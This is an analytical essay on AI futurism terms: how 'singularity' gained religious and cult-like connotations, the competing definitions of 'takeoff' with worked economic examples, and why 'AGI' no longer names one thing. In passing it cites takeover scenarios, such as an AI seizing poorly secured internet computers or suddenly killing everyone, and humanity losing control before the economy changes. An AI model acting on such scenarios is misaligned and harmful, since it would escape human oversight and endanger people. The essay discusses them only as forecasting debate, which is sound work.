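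In both posts, Templeton complained that the word described the event badly and conveyed nothing to the public. He did not mention religion. "Takeoff" did become more common, though it later acquired several meanings.

### Three meanings that conflict

Templeton and Atkins were partly talking about different events. In a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity. Each has a modest core claim and a strong claim.

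| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, making the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what a superhuman one will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
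| Intelligence explosion | Cleverer minds can use their intelligence to make themselves cleverer still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The last strong claim depends on a threshold, as a nuclear chain reaction does. If each improvement triggered 0.9 others on average, one improvement would lead to 10 in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), and the process would die out. With an average of 1.1, each round would be larger than the one before.

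Yudkowsky thought that the core claims supported one another but that the strong claims tended to conflict. A forecaster might, for example, extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the computers of 2099. The strong event horizon claim rules out that prediction, because making it would mean outguessing a superior mind. If the strong intelligence explosion claim is true, the forecast is too slow, because designers who think at the speed of transistors will improve chips faster than human engineers did. These two claims are also hard to combine, because nobody can know that an absolutely unpredictable future will include a surge to the limits of physics.

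Yudkowsky had been unhappy with Kurzweil's usage for years. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), he recalled that Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but had said the singularity would not start to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. The gap makes no sense if the singularity is the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so he concluded that Kurzweil was using the word for the ordinary progress of technology.

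This is an opponent's account, but the definition Kurzweil later published is consistent with it. That definition, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that human life will be "irreversibly transformed", and doesn't mention superhuman intelligence. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* also found this vaguer than the earlier sense. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, the philosopher Max More distinguished a singularity in which AI leaves humans behind from a "surge" into a posthuman era, in which the rate of change need not come anywhere near infinity.

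The word's meaning broadened further at Singularity University, which has offered courses since 2008. According to Transpolitica, the organisation uses "singularity" for the rapid disruption when a new technology becomes more useful than an old one, as when digital photography replaced film. In this sense, many singularities have already happened, and most people lived through them without much difficulty.

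### How the religious comparison took hold

Yudkowsky's 2007 post also described a "dreaded fourth meaning" of "singularity", which he named "Apocalyptism". In this meaning, some "crazy nerds" were expecting an unspecified huge event. His description ended with "It's geek religion, man." He blamed this meaning on people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity.

Some of the religious language came from Vinge himself, not only from careless outsiders. In 1993 he wrote of "transcendental events". He also imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and said he might wish to become one of these gods, though he doubted anyone could arrange such a hopeful outcome.

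The most durable joke about the singularity compares it to the Rapture, when, according to some Protestants, Christ will take believers to heaven. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction attributes the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, and the Los Angeles Review of Books calls his use of it "clearly dismissive and ironic". But some enthusiasts made much the same joke. In 1999, the technology business magazine Red Herring reported that the Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, jokingly spoke of "the technorapture". Cory Doctorow later wrote in a note on his stories with Stross that they had "nicked" the title *The Rapture of the Nerds* from MacLeod.

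Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gave critics more grounds for comparing the singularity to religion. One chapter is titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian" and includes a section called "The Singularity as Transcendence". The last of Kurzweil's six epochs of history is "The Universe Wakes Up". In the prologue, he says the religion of his upbringing was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". Some of this is playful, such as the chapter title, which echoes John F. Kennedy's speech in Berlin. But Kurzweil also used "singularitarian" as a name for a kind of person, defined as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life.

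Wesley J. Smith (2011), a lawyer who writes about bioethics, compared the singularity with the Rapture point by point. He wrote that believers in each expect it at a specific moment, on faith, and hope that it will defeat death and bring in a new age. The comparison fits some versions of the singularity better than others. Vinge expected a specific event but thought it might exterminate humanity, while Kurzweil hoped to defeat death but denied that the singularity was a discrete event. In *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, the science journalist John Horgan referred to the "Singularity" cult and added that "cult" was his own term.

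The blog post *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* (Singularity Utopia, 2011) protested that the singularity was "the opposite of religion" because it meant confidence in human powers instead of supernatural ones. This is a fair point about the content of the belief, though the name "Singularity Utopia" probably made it less persuasive.

### Giving up the word, and keeping it

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and that the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two brands. The announcement did not mention religion or cults, but it reported market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".

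A commenter in the online discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* wrote that the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave new people "all kinds of weird initial associations". These associations may have made the institute's old name easier to give up, but there is little evidence that they caused the change.

Nick Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" partly because of its connotations. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he complained that people had used it confusedly in many senses, and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Because most of these senses and associations were irrelevant to his argument, he could write about an "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" instead. These terms were enough because he needed only one of Yudkowsky's three meanings. He said his book was not about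 "technological acceleration", and an author writing about that would have needed a different substitute.

In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, George Dvorsky and Ramez Naam both wanted to retire the word, though they disagreed about the future of AI. Naam, a novelist, thought superhuman AI was much harder and further away than enthusiasts believed. He objected that "singularity" means dividing by zero, that people used it for very different things, and that its "quasi-religious" aura encouraged them to treat the singularity as the answer to illness, poverty and climate change. Dvorsky, a journalist, was convinced that machine superintelligence would come, but thought the word's baggage had made "Singularity-denialism fashionable". He suggested "Machine Intelligence Explosion" or "Superintelligent Digital Ecologies", which is more descriptive but was unlikely to catch on.

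The blog post *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023) complains that the "Rapture" sense of "singularity" has taken over, leaving no term for von Neumann's original idea of runaway technological progress. Its author had been using "Whitewater world" but did not think it was very good, and asked readers for a better term, as Templeton had done more than 18 years earlier.

Many people kept using the word "singularity". Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, and a review in The New Republic, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, found his concept "somewhat hard to pin down by design". In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the essay "The Gentle Singularity", which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine.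 Although he mentions an event horizon, his idea is much closer to accelerating change than to Vinge's singularity, since people can apparently follow a gentle singularity as it happens. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced on X that "We have entered the Singularity". This is easier to say of a long period than of a single event, because nobody has to identify when it began.

### Loaded language and the vocabulary of a group

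A word has a religious connotation if it suggests that its subject resembles something in religion, such as salvation or the end of the world. It has a cult-like connotation if it makes listeners suspect that the speaker belongs to a closed group whose members take its central beliefs on trust, defer to its leaders and treat doubt as a failing. The suspicion may be wrong, and a real cult may use words that sound ordinary.

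The idea of loaded language comes from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied the "thought reform" of prisoners and others in Communist China. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) lists "loading the language" among eight features of groups that try to control their members' thinking. Loading the language typically produces "thought-terminating clichés", short phrases that people treat as the beginning and end of any analysis. In thought reform, for example, people used "bourgeois mentality" to dismiss the wish to express oneself, explore other ideas or reach a balanced political judgment. Lifton also borrowed the phrases "god terms", for words such as "progress" that stand for ultimate good, and "devil terms", for words such as "capitalist" that stand for ultimate evil.

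Lifton admitted that every organisation has some such language. He quoted the linguist Edward Sapir's remark that "He talks like us" amounts to "He is one of us". The loading is more extreme in a totalist group, where the jargon expresses claims to certainty and accompanies the other features of totalism, such as control of communication and compulsory confession. A special vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of a cult. It is more useful to ask separately whether a word marks its user as a member of a group and whether it discourages further thought.

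"Foom", which imitates the sound of something going off, means a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities through self-improvement. Using the word marks someone as an insider, because few outsiders would understand it. But Hanson and Yudkowsky used it in a long debate about whether such a rise would happen, so the word did not stop them from thinking about the idea.

"P(doom)" uses the notation of probability theory for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction. Asking for someone's p(doom) also signals membership in a group, but the answer is a number, and two people with different numbers have something to discuss. However, they may compare only the numbers and not what each of them means by "doom". If one person means extinction by 2040 and the other means a permanent loss of human control at any time, 10% and 50% could express the same view of the future.

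"AGI-pilled" is closer to what Lifton described. It refers to someone who has become convinced that AGI is coming soon and will matter enormously, and it alludes to the red pill in the film *The Matrix*, which shows the hero the truth about the world. The metaphor implies that people who disagree have not yet seen the truth, when they may have considered the same evidence and found it unconvincing. Some people use the word ironically, but the irony depends on everyone recognising the comparison to a conversion.

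The other side has a similar term in "doomer." People who think fears of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated use it, much like a devil term, for those who hold such fears. Calling someone a doomer labels the person without answering their argument. The term also lumps together people who think disaster is nearly certain and people who think a 5% risk is too high.

Whether "singularity" is a thought-terminating cliché depends on who is using it. It is one in Naam's examples, where people stop worrying about climate change because they expect the singularity to deal with it. But Yudkowsky used the word in a 2007 post to separate three arguments and find contradictions between them.

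### Where the suspicion comes from

A new name would not remove every cause of the cult-like connotation, because one cause is the claim itself. The abstract of Vinge's 1993 essay predicts that humans will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. Both sentences sound like prophecy, though neither contains the word "singularity". As a rough test, if the claim still sounds religious when restated in plain words, the word was not the main problem.

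Vinge wrote "a kind of singularity" in 1983 and "the Singularity" in 1993, explaining that the capitalised form was for the purposes of that paper. The capital letter and definite article make the word look like the name of a unique event that everyone should already know about, such as the Flood or the Rapture. Steve liked this effect, but Templeton did not. Authors can easily avoid it by writing the word with a small "s", as Bostrom did.

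The behaviour of some people who used the term also contributed. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 planned to message friends or strangers about the singularity by 20:45 on the first day of every month, and believed that greater awareness would make it come sooner. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote "We are people with a cause", and complained that Kurzweil had not urged students to take up singularity-related professions. Recruitment does not prove that a movement is a cult, since environmentalists and political parties also recruit, but people who dislike how a movement behaves will also dislike any new name it adopts.

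Finally, opponents supplied labels such as "cult", which was Horgan's judgment of Kurzweil's followers. Later writers who repeat such labels add no new evidence, but repetition can still change what a word suggests. The 2023 blog post wrongly traced "The Rapture of the Nerds" to Stross and Doctorow's book, though they had taken the phrase from MacLeod. By 2023 the phrase was familiar enough to define the singularity for people who had never read MacLeod's novel, in which a character used it as a joke.

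### A larger criticism, and some replies

Critics have compared the singularity to the Rapture, and some also criticize the ideologies behind the pursuit of AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argued that this pursuit grew out of overlapping ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that people use visions of utopia and apocalypse to justify building systems too loosely specified to test properly, and that these visions draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. They recommend building systems with well-defined purposes instead.

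The word's history gives some support to the historical part of this argument. More, who led the Extropians, debated the singularity with Kurzweil, and Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued about Kurzweil on the same mailing list. But people within the "bundle" disagreed so much that Yudkowsky said he could not ethically help spread Kurzweil's model, because he thought it was wrong. A shared history does not show that everyone in it held the same beliefs, or that a researcher who wants to build AGI today holds any of them. The point about testing is serious regardless of this history. "TESCREAL" can itself become a devil term if people use it to dismiss an argument by naming the group it came from.

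In October 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published Will Douglas Heaven's essay *How AGI Became the Most Consequential Conspiracy Theory of Our Time*. Heaven argued that belief in AGI persists for many of the same reasons as belief in conspiracies. For example, the idea is vague enough to survive failed predictions, and believers feel they have seen something others have missed. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because conspiracy theories usually involve a secret plot, while AI companies announce their plans to investors. Heaven's point about vagueness is stronger, because if nobody has said what would count as AGI, a forecaster can always say it is still coming or has already arrived.

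Defenders of this vocabulary often point out, correctly, that every specialism has jargon, and Lifton conceded much the same. But this is a reply only to the complaint that insiders talk strangely. It doesn't justify "AGI-pilled", because that term has no technical meaning.

They also reply that a claim can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Astronomers predict that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody rejects this prediction because it is apocalyptic. The resemblance is still a reason to be careful about testimony. Someone who longs to escape death may accept a weak argument that technology will soon make this possible, so that person's confidence is poor evidence. People still have to evaluate the argument itself, as well as the forecasts. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. People can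 check this in 2031 if they have agreed by then on what counts as greater-than-human intelligence.

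## What "takeoff" measures

Templeton recommended "takeoff" in 2008 because everyone knows what an aircraft does when it takes off. With AI, it is less obvious what the term refers to. Some writers mean the abilities of a single AI system, others mean the output of the world economy, and others mean progress that breaks from its past trend. Two people who both expect a "fast takeoff" may therefore expect different things, and one may even expect what the other calls a slow takeoff.

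### Five definitions

People were arguing about a "hard takeoff" in 1998, but the best-known account is Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008). Yudkowsky compared an AI that can rewrite its own algorithms to an investor who uses the interest on a bond to buy more bonds. If the investor spends the interest instead, the total received grows linearly, y = mt, where t is time and m is the rate of return. If the investor reinvests it, growth is proportional to the amount already held, dy/dt = my, so the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would either run out of improvements quickly or improve extremely fast, which he called going "FOOM". A pace that people could comfortably follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered very unlikely.

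He also described jumps that do not depend on better algorithms. The brains of human ancestors grew fivefold over about five million years, whereas an AI that took over poorly secured computers on the internet might acquire five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

One reader objected that m can take any value, so the equation has no keyhole and no dividing line between fast and slow. The AI's ability doubles about every seven years if m is 0.1 a year, and every two and a half days if m is 100. Another reader, Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff while admitting that nobody could calculate its course. Yudkowsky replied that an astronomer who can't predict an asteroid's exact path can still estimate how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is fair, but the size of the gap depends on which values of m are plausible, and Yudkowsky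 did not estimate them.

Yudkowsky's definition covers both how fast the rise is and where it happens. He expected it to take weeks or hours and to happen inside one AI, which would end up far cleverer than anything else in the world. Hanson disagreed that it would happen inside one AI, but he argued that world output might double every few months if software copies of human brains could do people's jobs. If a "soft" takeoff means the opposite of a hard one, Hanson's scenario counts as soft despite its speed.

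In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom measured takeoff in clock time. A takeoff is slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. It starts when a system reaches roughly human-level intelligence and ends when the system's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. These classes are useful because they show how much time governments would have to react, but the start and end of a takeoff are harder to identify. AI systems pass people at different tasks in different years, so they may never be at the human level in general. And if people become more capable by using AI, it is unclear whether the level a system must exceed rises too.

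In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a rule based on economic output instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. The rule requires no judgment about intelligence, and people can apply a version of it to the past. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for times when world output had doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard.

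A fifth definition is based on surprise, and calls a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as people would have expected by extrapolating past progress. Some readers preferred the word "gradual", because a mathematically continuous curve can still be almost vertical. Whether a takeoff counts as continuous also depends on which period a forecaster extrapolates from. Someone extrapolating from the 1700s would have badly underestimated technological progress in the 1800s.

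| Meaning | What it measures | Unit | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff, or foom (Yudkowsky) | The rise of one AI's abilities above everyone else's | Weeks or hours | The AI can do AI research well enough to improve itself | The AI is far cleverer than anything else |
| Distributed growth (Hanson) | Growth of the whole economy, with AI ability spread over many projects | Months per doubling of output | Machines can replace human workers cheaply | None given |
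| Slow, moderate or fast takeoff (Bostrom) | Time between two levels of intelligence | Minutes to centuries | Roughly human-level AI | AI vastly more intelligent than all humanity combined |
| Slow or fast takeoff (Christiano) | The order in which output doubles | Years per doubling of output | The first four-year doubling | The first one-year doubling |
| Continuous takeoff | Departure from the past trend | Difference between forecast and result | None given | None given |

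### Two imaginary economies

Suppose world output is 100 at the start of 2027. On path A, it doubles over the next four years, growing about 19% a year, and doubles again in the following year. On path B, it grows by 3% a year until 2040 and then doubles in six months.

| Date | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 100 | 100 |
| Start of 2031 | 200 | 113 |
| Start of 2032 | 400 | 116 |
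| Start of 2040 | | 147 |
| Middle of 2040 | | 294 |

Christiano's rule classes A as slow because the four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling begins. It classes B as fast because output grows by only about 13% in any four years before 2040. But the "slow" takeoff ends eight years before the "fast" one begins. Counting from 2027, people on path A would have less time to prepare but more warning from the economy.

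Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should similarly come before a two-year one. Path A may narrowly fail this test, because if output had been growing by 3% a year before 2027, it would have risen by only about 86% in the eight years before the first two-year doubling began. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the addition is part of the rule or only an illustration of it.

Neither path is enough to determine how Bostrom would class it, because his classes depend on when AI reaches certain levels of intelligence. On path A, AI might reach the human level in 2027 and strong superintelligence in 2031, which would be a moderate takeoff. Or less capable AI might produce the first doubling, then reach the human level on a Monday in 2031 and superintelligence that Wednesday. Bostrom would call this takeoff fast, and Christiano would call it slow. On path B, AI might go from the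 human level to superintelligence in two days in January 2040, or over four years of secret progress in a laboratory, from 2036 to 2040.

Output can also rise suddenly when AI itself does not. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this argument with an economy divided into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. For example, suppose the ordinary part starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while the AI part starts at 0.25 and quadruples every year. The total over the next five years is:

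100, 104, 110, 125, 177, 372

The AI part grows by the same factor every year, with no jumps, but for the first three years it is too small to affect total output much. Output grows by only about 76% in the first four years, then more than doubles in the fifth, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's rule.

Some critics think output is the wrong thing to measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whose objection appears in *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, cares more about whether people will get warnings and how many groups will have powerful AI. He argues that humanity might lose control of its future before AI has much effect on output. For instance, European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, when world output had barely begun to accelerate. A reader answered that the conquerors' own economies were probably already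 growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, up from 0.14% a year over the previous five centuries.

Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to the rule. He thought growth would probably stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Output would then never double in a year, so the rule would have nothing to classify. The same would be true if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology and output never doubled in a year, and output figures in the two futures would look the same until everyone died.

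### Arnold's complaint

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Raymond Arnold complained that people were using "slow" to mean smooth. He had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. He thought Christiano had popularised the term, and noted that Christiano happened to expect both smoother progress and a later arrival of advanced AI. But these expectations are independent. In this field, "timelines" are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, while "takeoff" describes what happens around its arrival.

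Arnold even expected a smooth takeoff to come sooner on average, because AI would help to develop more AI along the way. The post that reports Kokotajlo's objection had argued for a similar conclusion by October 2022, and recommended "gradual" and "sudden" in place of "slow" and "fast". Suppose explosive growth requires 20 more years of research at today's pace. If AI doesn't help until then, explosive growth begins in 20 years. If AI tools double the pace after five years and raise it to five times today's after ten, researchers will do 5 + 10 = 15 years' worth of work in the first ten years and the remaining five years' worth in one more, so explosive growth begins in 11 years.

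This argument assumes that both worlds need the same amount of research. The original title left out that condition, and the author added it after a reader pointed out that one person can consistently expect a foom next week while another expects a gradual takeoff between 2150 and 2200, because they disagree about how hard AGI is to build. Other readers thought that holding the difficulty constant wasn't enough. For example, if investors were already spending as much as researchers could use, any extra money attracted by useful early systems would not speed up research. The conclusion is plausible but not true by definition, which is a good reason to have separate words for the speed and the date of takeoff.

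Arnold proposed "smooth" and "sharp". He was also happy with "soft" and "hard", which had a longer history and were perhaps less likely to be misheard as "short". He would have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous", but thought they had too many syllables for people to keep using them. When a reader said that anyone trying to change the vocabulary should have settled on one option, Arnold replied that he had worried about that three years earlier and ended up publishing nothing. He added a poll whose options included "gradual/abrupt", "predictable/unpredictable" and "long/short".

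He also predicted that the confusion would do harm outside the forum. He expected policymakers who were starting to hear about slow and fast takeoffs to waste time, and many to be misled in their planning for AI because they mistook smoothness for a late arrival. For example, a minister might hear that experts expect a slow takeoff and conclude that AI policy can wait until the next parliament. Arnold was willing to bet money on "significant real-world consequences" if someone could state the bet precisely. He did not name a policymaker who had made the mistake, and such cases would be hard to find, since a minister who delays usually has several reasons. There is better evidence that people misunderstand the term, since Arnold had done so himself.

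### What readers wanted instead

One reader defended the word "slow" after looking at a graph of the two kinds of takeoff. The reader thought the gradual curve was obviously slower because it was less steep, even though it started earlier. Someone who leaves Los Angeles by car on Monday may reach New York before someone who flies there on Friday, but nobody would say that flying is slower. So "slow" can be literally correct, but people may still misunderstand it, because "faster" can also mean "sooner", as in "the pizza will get here faster if we order now".

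Another reader thought "smooth" and "sharp" described the wrong property. This reader cared most about the time between the first AI that could transform the world and the first that was far better than people at nearly everything. That time can be short even if progress is smooth. Suppose training the earlier system takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations and training the later one takes 10³⁴. The later system needs only about three times as much computing, so it might follow within a year, even if both are decades away. Such a takeoff would be smooth, short and late, and neither of Arnold's pairs would convey all three properties.

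A third reply was that any pair of opposites gives too little information, because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. This reader preferred to name a start and an end and give the number of years between them. For government planning, the start might be when senior officials realise what is coming, and the end might be when AI systems first become able to take over the world. Others suggested a shorter version of the same idea, such as a "days-long" or "years-long" takeoff. These terms would be an improvement, but people would still need to specify the start and end.

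Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) shows how much difference the endpoints make. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He gave separate probabilities for tasks in the whole economy and tasks in AI research, both assuming that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Length of takeoff | Probability, counting tasks in the whole economy | Probability, counting tasks in AI research |
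|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | About 10% | |
| Under 1 year | About 25% | About 10% |
| Under 3 years | About 50% | About 30% |
| Under 10 years | About 80% | About 70% |

Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would therefore already be speeding up its own development, and the remaining 80% would follow sooner. The chance of a takeoff in less than a year is 10% in one column and 25% in the other, though Davidson made both forecasts with the same model. Someone who heard the two figures without knowing what each measured might think he had changed his mind.

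In the Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander admitted that he had previously called this kind of forecast a slow takeoff, which Davidson considered a misnomer. Alexander compared such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but still terrifying. Davidson's central estimate was that going from 20% to 100% would take three years, and that reaching significantly superhuman AI would take one more. These durations are clearer than "slow" and show why the word was misleading.

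Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, shifted his main question from whether takeoff would be fast or slow to whether it would be "concentrated" in one organisation in one country or "distributed" over many. This revives the part of Yudkowsky and Hanson's argument about where takeoff would happen. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, agreed that the question was important but found the new words ambiguous too. A few companies might develop all the best models, while many others run them as services and billions of users decide what they do. Barnett therefore distinguished concentration in development, in the provision of services and in control. He thought development was becoming concentrated but control was still fairly diffuse.

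A reader replied that a company that owns the models and the machines could cut everyone else off, so control depends on the other two. Barnett compared the users to businesses that rent Amazon's servers. Amazon could in principle take the servers back, but it needs its customers, and contracts bind it. If a company did manage to seize control, Barnett argued, people would have been wrong about who had control, but the distinction would still be sound. The distinction is useful because it lets the two sides locate their disagreement. But a single short post had split Ngo's replacement for "fast" and "slow" into three separate questions.

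### Usage in 2025 and 2026

By early 2026, "slow" and "fast" were still in use, but careful writers explained what they meant by them. Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, used both words in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She thought Bostrom's endpoints, AGI and superintelligence, had become too slippery, so she measured takeoff by progress in physical technology such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. Suppose in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. Cotra asked how many years of progress, at the old human pace, they would then make in each calendar year.

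On the fast view, AI first improves its own software for some months, while physical technology changes little. The improved AI then takes months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself so quickly until machines have also automated the physical work behind it, such as making chips. Progress is more gradual and its effects are visible earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years. Cotra suspected that most people who doubt the dangers of AI expect neither, and think that automated science will speed progress up modestly or just stop it from slowing down.

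Cotra's measure helps explain disagreements about policy. The leading country may be able to dominate the others if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, but this is much less likely if it becomes a lead of one year. But the measure starts from an event that people may also date differently, and it would not register an AI that seized power before inventing anything.

Cotra also wrote that people who expect a slower takeoff probably expect longer timelines. She was comparing people with different beliefs about how hard AI progress is, and those who think it is hard will expect both a later start and a slower rise. This is compatible with the earlier argument that gradual takeoffs come sooner, because that argument assumes a fixed level of difficulty. She also pointed out that forecasters with very short timelines often use a mild definition of AGI, which moves the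 start of takeoff earlier and so makes the takeoff look longer.

Researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, mostly used "explosion" and said what was exploding. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treated an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion separately. The distinction matters because a better design for a factory does not build the factory. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, then divided the intelligence explosion according to what AI improves:

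- software alone
- software and the technology of chips
- software, chip technology and the production of chips

The first type could happen inside one company, since it needs no new factories. The third would involve many industries and probably many countries. Naming the cause this way gives a reader some idea of both speed and the concentration of power, without either pair of adjectives.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also distinguished growth that is faster than exponential from growth that becomes infinite by a definite date. Economists often write the growth of an AI's capability A as dA/dt = kAʳ. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is even slightly more than 1, A becomes infinite at a finite time. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, which this equation can't represent. For example, if dA/dt = A log A, an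 AI whose capability starts at 10 reaches about 520 after one unit of time and about 24 million after two, but its capability is still finite at every later date.

An infinite rise also requires the time between one AI and its successor to shrink towards zero. Ehn's argument that computers might double in speed infinitely often within four years met this condition, because each doubling took half as long as the one before. If each new generation took at least a month, at most 48 could fit into those four years, however large the improvements were. The paper also notes that in recent models, A is often defined as the efficiency with which AI uses computers. Strictly speaking, such models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in its intelligence.

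An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, keeps "slow" and "fast" but discusses continuity and the number of leading AI systems separately. It describes a fast takeoff as one that lasts perhaps days or hours and involves faster-than-exponential growth. But growth can be faster than exponential without being a fast takeoff. According to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses, human population has grown faster than exponentially over much of the last million years.

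The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still speaks of "takeoff speeds" but starts from named milestones. One is the "Automated Coder", which arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In a 2026 update, the group moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. This change in timeline doesn't by itself change the forecast of how long takeoff will last once it begins.

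Arnold's preferred words therefore did not displace "slow" and "fast", though "hard" and "soft" remained available, as they had since the 1990s. The advice to state a start, an end and a quantity was more successful, perhaps because writers could follow it without persuading others to change their vocabulary, but it had less effect outside technical forecasting. When Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", he did not say what he was measuring. World output was nowhere near doubling in four years, so nobody could yet confirm a takeoff by Christiano's rule. For Bostrom, whether takeoff had started would have depended on whether AI had reached the human level.

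## Why "AGI" no longer names one thing

Arguments about AGI are also usually about whether AI has reached the human level. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both announced that AGI had arrived, or more or less had. Many researchers looked at the same test results and disagreed.

The term "AGI" caused less trouble when it only marked a contrast with existing systems. When Goertzel and his colleagues revived it in the early 2000s, working AI systems were narrow, meaning that each did one thing, such as reading postcodes, spotting card fraud or filtering spam. People who said they wanted to build AGI meant a system that wasn't limited to one such task, and nobody needed to know exactly how capable it would be.

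People could use "AGI" for different systems because all of them were far from being built. The differences between those systems would hardly matter until developers reached the nearest one.

### What the definitions count

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to something people care about, but economic value isn't a cognitive ability. A machine that is no cleverer than a worker can still replace them because it is cheaper. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation, told the Australian magazine Information Age that what counts as valuable also depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The threshold can also move as machines approach it. If AI makes translation almost free, translation may no longer be economically valuable work.

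Google DeepMind has described AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. This excludes physical work such as plumbing, but leaves open which tasks and which humans to use for the comparison. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by DeepMind researchers, replaced the single threshold with a grid of breadth and performance. Performance rises from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". The paper placed the leading chatbots of the time at "Emerging AGI". The next level, "Competent AGI", was the closest to what most people had meant by "AGI".

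A third approach is based on human intelligence testing. In 2025, 33 authors defined AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad domains, and adapted tests of ten of these domains for machines. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%, according to Fortune (2026). It had a great deal of knowledge but very little ability to store new long-term memories. A single percentage doesn't show this unevenness, because a system half as good as an adult in every domain could get about the same score as one that did very well in half of them and very badly in the rest.

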